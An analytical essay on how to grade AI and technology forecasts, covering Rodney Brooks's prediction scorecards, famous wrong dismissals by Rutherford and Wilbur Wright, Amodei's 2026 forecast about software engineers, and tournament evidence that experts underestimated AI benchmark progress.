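Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judges that his predictions have "held up pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic overall. Many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic. He correctly predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from research that was already published. Large language models fit this, and the paper behind their design dates from 2017. He admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be and was lucky with the exact year.

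Brooks's labels don't include probabilities, so nobody can tell whether he was as confident as he should have been. One of his earlier scorecards counts 14 correct predictions, one that was too pessimistic and, for the first time, one that was too optimistic. That is roughly the record to expect if he was 90% sure each time. If he was only 60% sure each time, he should have been wrong about six times in 16, so the same record would mean he had been far too cautious.

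A "no earlier than" prediction also can't be marked wrong because its date was too early. Brooks predicted that a robot able to give elderly people several kinds of physical help, such as getting them out of bed and washing them, would come no earlier than 2028. He now thinks it is much further away and marks the prediction correct. It would be correct whether the robot arrived in 2028 or 2070. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) says he may change the colour of such a prediction if the event still hasn't happened years later, to show that he was too optimistic, and he has since done so at least once. Giving a "by" date as well would be a better remedy. For dexterous robot hands, for example, he predicts general availability no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, although he adds "I hope!" to the later date.

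The meaning of a target can also change before a prediction's deadline. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco. He hasn't marked himself wrong, because remote staff can help Waymo's cars when they get stuck, and in 2018 people took "driverless" to mean that the car drove without human help. He also complains that Waymo rarely drops him right at his house. He has a category for such cases called "hemming and hawing", which covers things that seem to have happened but fall short of what companies had promised.

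Brooks has a reasonable case, but a passenger behind an empty driver's seat could just as reasonably say that he was wrong by eight years. Readers who had seen only his 2018 wording would judge better than Brooks whether it ruled out remote help, because he knows about Waymo and has a record to defend.

Brooks has been more flexible about another taxi prediction, that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), he counts services with remote staff. This makes the prediction easier to refute but adds little risk, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025, planned to double that in 2026, and would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would probably have to mark it wrong. An outside judge would insist on one definition of "driverless"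 for both predictions.

In the same review he settled seven predictions before their dates had passed, six of them in his own favour. Some of these judgments are very safe. He had said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. Others are themselves forecasts. He ruled out a robot that carries parcels from a van into a house before 2028 because nobody had given a plausible demonstration. He is probably right, since robots are slow to build and test, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from almost nothing to over 60% within six months. He could have marked the prediction as "on course" instead without losing anything.

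He judged the seventh prediction wrong. He had expected suborbital tourist flights to run more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business was still building new vehicles and the other had paused its flights for two years.

### Rutherford's moonshine and Wright's fifty years

Few sceptics keep records like these, so people arguing about AI often cite famous mistakes instead. Ballmer's remark about the iPhone is one, but people who want to show that experts can't foresee breakthroughs usually choose Ernest Rutherford and Wilbur Wright.

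Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *The Times* reported the next day that he had called the splitting of atoms a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy" and said that anyone who looked to it for power was "talking moonshine". He gave no timeframe. He had just described experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

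If Rutherford meant that method, he was right. But *The Times* has him dismissing power from the transformation of atoms in general, and on that he was wrong. According to his own recollections, the physicist Leo Szilard was provoked by the newspaper report into thinking of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons to split others. A team in Chicago achieved one in December 1942. How wrong Rutherford was depends on the period he had in mind:

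| If he meant | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The next five years | Right, as physicists discovered uranium fission only in December 1938 |
| The next ten years | Right about useful power, as the Chicago reactor first ran at about half a watt |
| The next 25 years | Wrong, as nuclear power stations were supplying electricity by the mid-1950s |
| Ever | Wrong |

Rutherford's public words may also have been more dismissive than his private opinion. In a 2011 article in *Physics in Perspective*, the historian John Jenkin points to Rutherford's private warning to Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, that nuclear research might one day matter for the country's defence. If Rutherford was less dismissive in private, anyone who inferred his probability from "moonshine" alone would have put it too low.

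Wilbur Wright did give a time frame. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. Wright said the shock of being so wrong had made him avoid predictions ever since.

This prediction was clearly wrong, but it is weak evidence about expert opinion. Wilbur Wright made the remark privately, after a disappointing season of glider tests, and we know of it only because he and Orville told the story later. In Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorised, Wilbur says that man would not fly within a thousand years. Within months of the remark, the brothers had built a wind tunnel and were testing wing shapes, which suggests that he thought flight within fifty years was more likely than the remark implied.

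The 2017 essay in which Yudkowsky described his conference question also uses Wright's remark, along with one by Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later led the Chicago team. In 1939, as Szilard recalled, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". A colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. A ten per cent forecast that comes true has a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor, though one forecast proves little.

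### The dismissals nobody remembers

People repeat these stories because the speakers were wrong. If Rutherford had dismissed an idea that never worked, nobody would quote him for it. Brooks's prediction about Hyperloop is unlikely to become as well known. He predicted that regular service, which would carry passengers between cities in pods through near-vacuum tubes, would not come in his lifetime, and he marked the prediction correct after the last of the Hyperloop companies closed.

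The effect on a score can be large. Suppose the sceptic in the earlier example had made 20 claims instead of five, each at 5%, and only one of the capabilities had arrived. Her Brier score would be about 0.05, better than the 0.07 of the rival who said 20% each time. But if people remember only the claim that failed, the rival does better, with 0.64 to her 0.90. A list of famous mistakes shows that experts can dismiss something shortly before it happens, but measuring how often they do so requires counting the correct dismissals too.

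Optimists have made many dated predictions that turned out wrong. In his January scorecard, Brooks lists 20 predictions about self-driving cars, all from around 2017 and mostly by company executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. He also recalls a forecast that air taxis would bring in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025, but actual revenue was zero. In October 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company's robotaxi fleet in Austin would grow to 500 vehicles by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, which would have brought it to about 60.

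This list has the same flaw as the list of wrong sceptics. Brooks has spent years arguing that such promises are hype, and executives' failed promises are easier to remember than the modest ones they kept. His count also depends on his strict definition of "driverless". Together, the two lists show only that confident people on both sides have been badly wrong.

### Amodei's six to twelve months

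Amodei's Davos forecast about software developers is a useful test because it is recent, has a date, and is available in his original words. Journalists reported a stronger claim than the one in the World Economic Forum transcript, where he says, after an "I don't know", that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do from start to finish.

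| Version | What AI will do | How sure | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in the transcript | Most, maybe all, of software engineers' work | "might" | Six to 12 months |
| Kahn's article | All software developers' work | "would" | Within a year |
| IBTimes UK headline | Make the coding profession disappear | "could" | Within a year |

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* (2026) dates the remark to 20 January 2026, so the 12 months end on 20 January 2027. It would be unfair to call the forecast false before then just because the first six months have passed.

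The evidence so far is against the stronger versions. In October, agents at OpenAI succeeded on only 35% of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person four to eight hours. Those were research tasks at one company, and Anthropic's own engineers may get better results. Still, a model that could do everything software engineers do should not fail at most tasks of that length, so the "all" version is very unlikely to come true by the deadline.

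"Most" is harder to judge because Amodei didn't say how to count. Some of Anthropic's engineers had told him that they no longer wrote code themselves and only edited what the model produced. AI may already do most of an engineer's work at some companies if that work is mostly typing code, but it is much further away if the work is mostly deciding what to build, checking the result and being responsible when it breaks. People had a similar argument about his earlier forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, marks that forecast "False in the relevant sense" and rejects lines of code as a measure.

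How badly he would score also depends on how readers interpret his wording. They could take "might" to mean anything from 20% to 70%, which would give Brier scores from 0.04 to 0.49 if the forecast fails. Someone who relied on Kahn and took "would" as 95% would give him 0.90. The fair verdict in January 2027 may be that he was wrong about "all", that there is no agreed answer on whether he was right about "most", and that his hedges were too vague to score.

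### What reviews of past predictions show

Reviews that grade many predictions at once are better evidence than single cases, as long as the reviewer didn't choose the predictions by how they turned out. *2025 in AI predictions* grades 12 predictions about all or part of 2025. Ten were that AI would advance in some way or have some large effect. Nine of those were wrong or probably wrong, and one was partly right. The ten included a claim that an AI agent would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months, and a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

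Only two of the 12 were sceptical. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor expected AI to keep failing at some word puzzle that people find easy, similar to one she had written, but she was wrong because she had underestimated reasoning models. One right prediction and one wrong one give almost no evidence of how often sceptics are right. The review describes its selection as a convenience sample and notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

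The same review lists predictions that weren't yet due, including an optimistic one that has done well. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, said that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. METR's estimates passed eight hours in February, at a 50% success rate. At 80%, the best figure in May was just over three hours, so whether the prediction came true depends on the success rate required, which it didn't state.

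The Forecasting Research Institute avoided part of the selection problem by giving everyone the same questions in advance. In 2022 it ran a tournament on long-term risks, and in 2025 it checked the forecasts that had come due, four of which concerned AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to each actual outcome.

| Result by summer 2025 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
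| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, despite their outstanding records on other subjects. The institute's 2026 panel seems to have repeated the mistake when it forecast task horizons. A forecaster who misjudged the general pace of language models would get all four wrong together, so these are not four independent failures. Even so, careful forecasters who had to give a number put the chance of a gold medal within three years at 2.3%, which is close to what many people mean by "nowhere close".

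These findings are compatible with Brooks's complaint that technology arrives late. The tournament questions were about test scores, while most of his predictions were about robots, cars and rockets in ordinary use, and he found even his own cautious dates a little too early. A listener in 2026 therefore has more reason to doubt that AI is nowhere close to passing some exam than to doubt that robots are nowhere close to bathing the elderly. Neither source covers the claims that matter most to many people, such as those about whole office jobs, where a model needs no new machinery but employers still have to trust it.

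To find out how often "nowhere close" turns out to be right, someone would have to collect such remarks before knowing their outcomes. A reader of the LessWrong review suggested a program that would gather and automatically grade every testable prediction by about 100 prominent AI commentators. The same program could search for "nowhere close" and similar phrases in, for example, every interview those people give in 2027. Readers could also write down their inferred probabilities for 2030 and 2035 during 2027, before they know which remarks will become famous.
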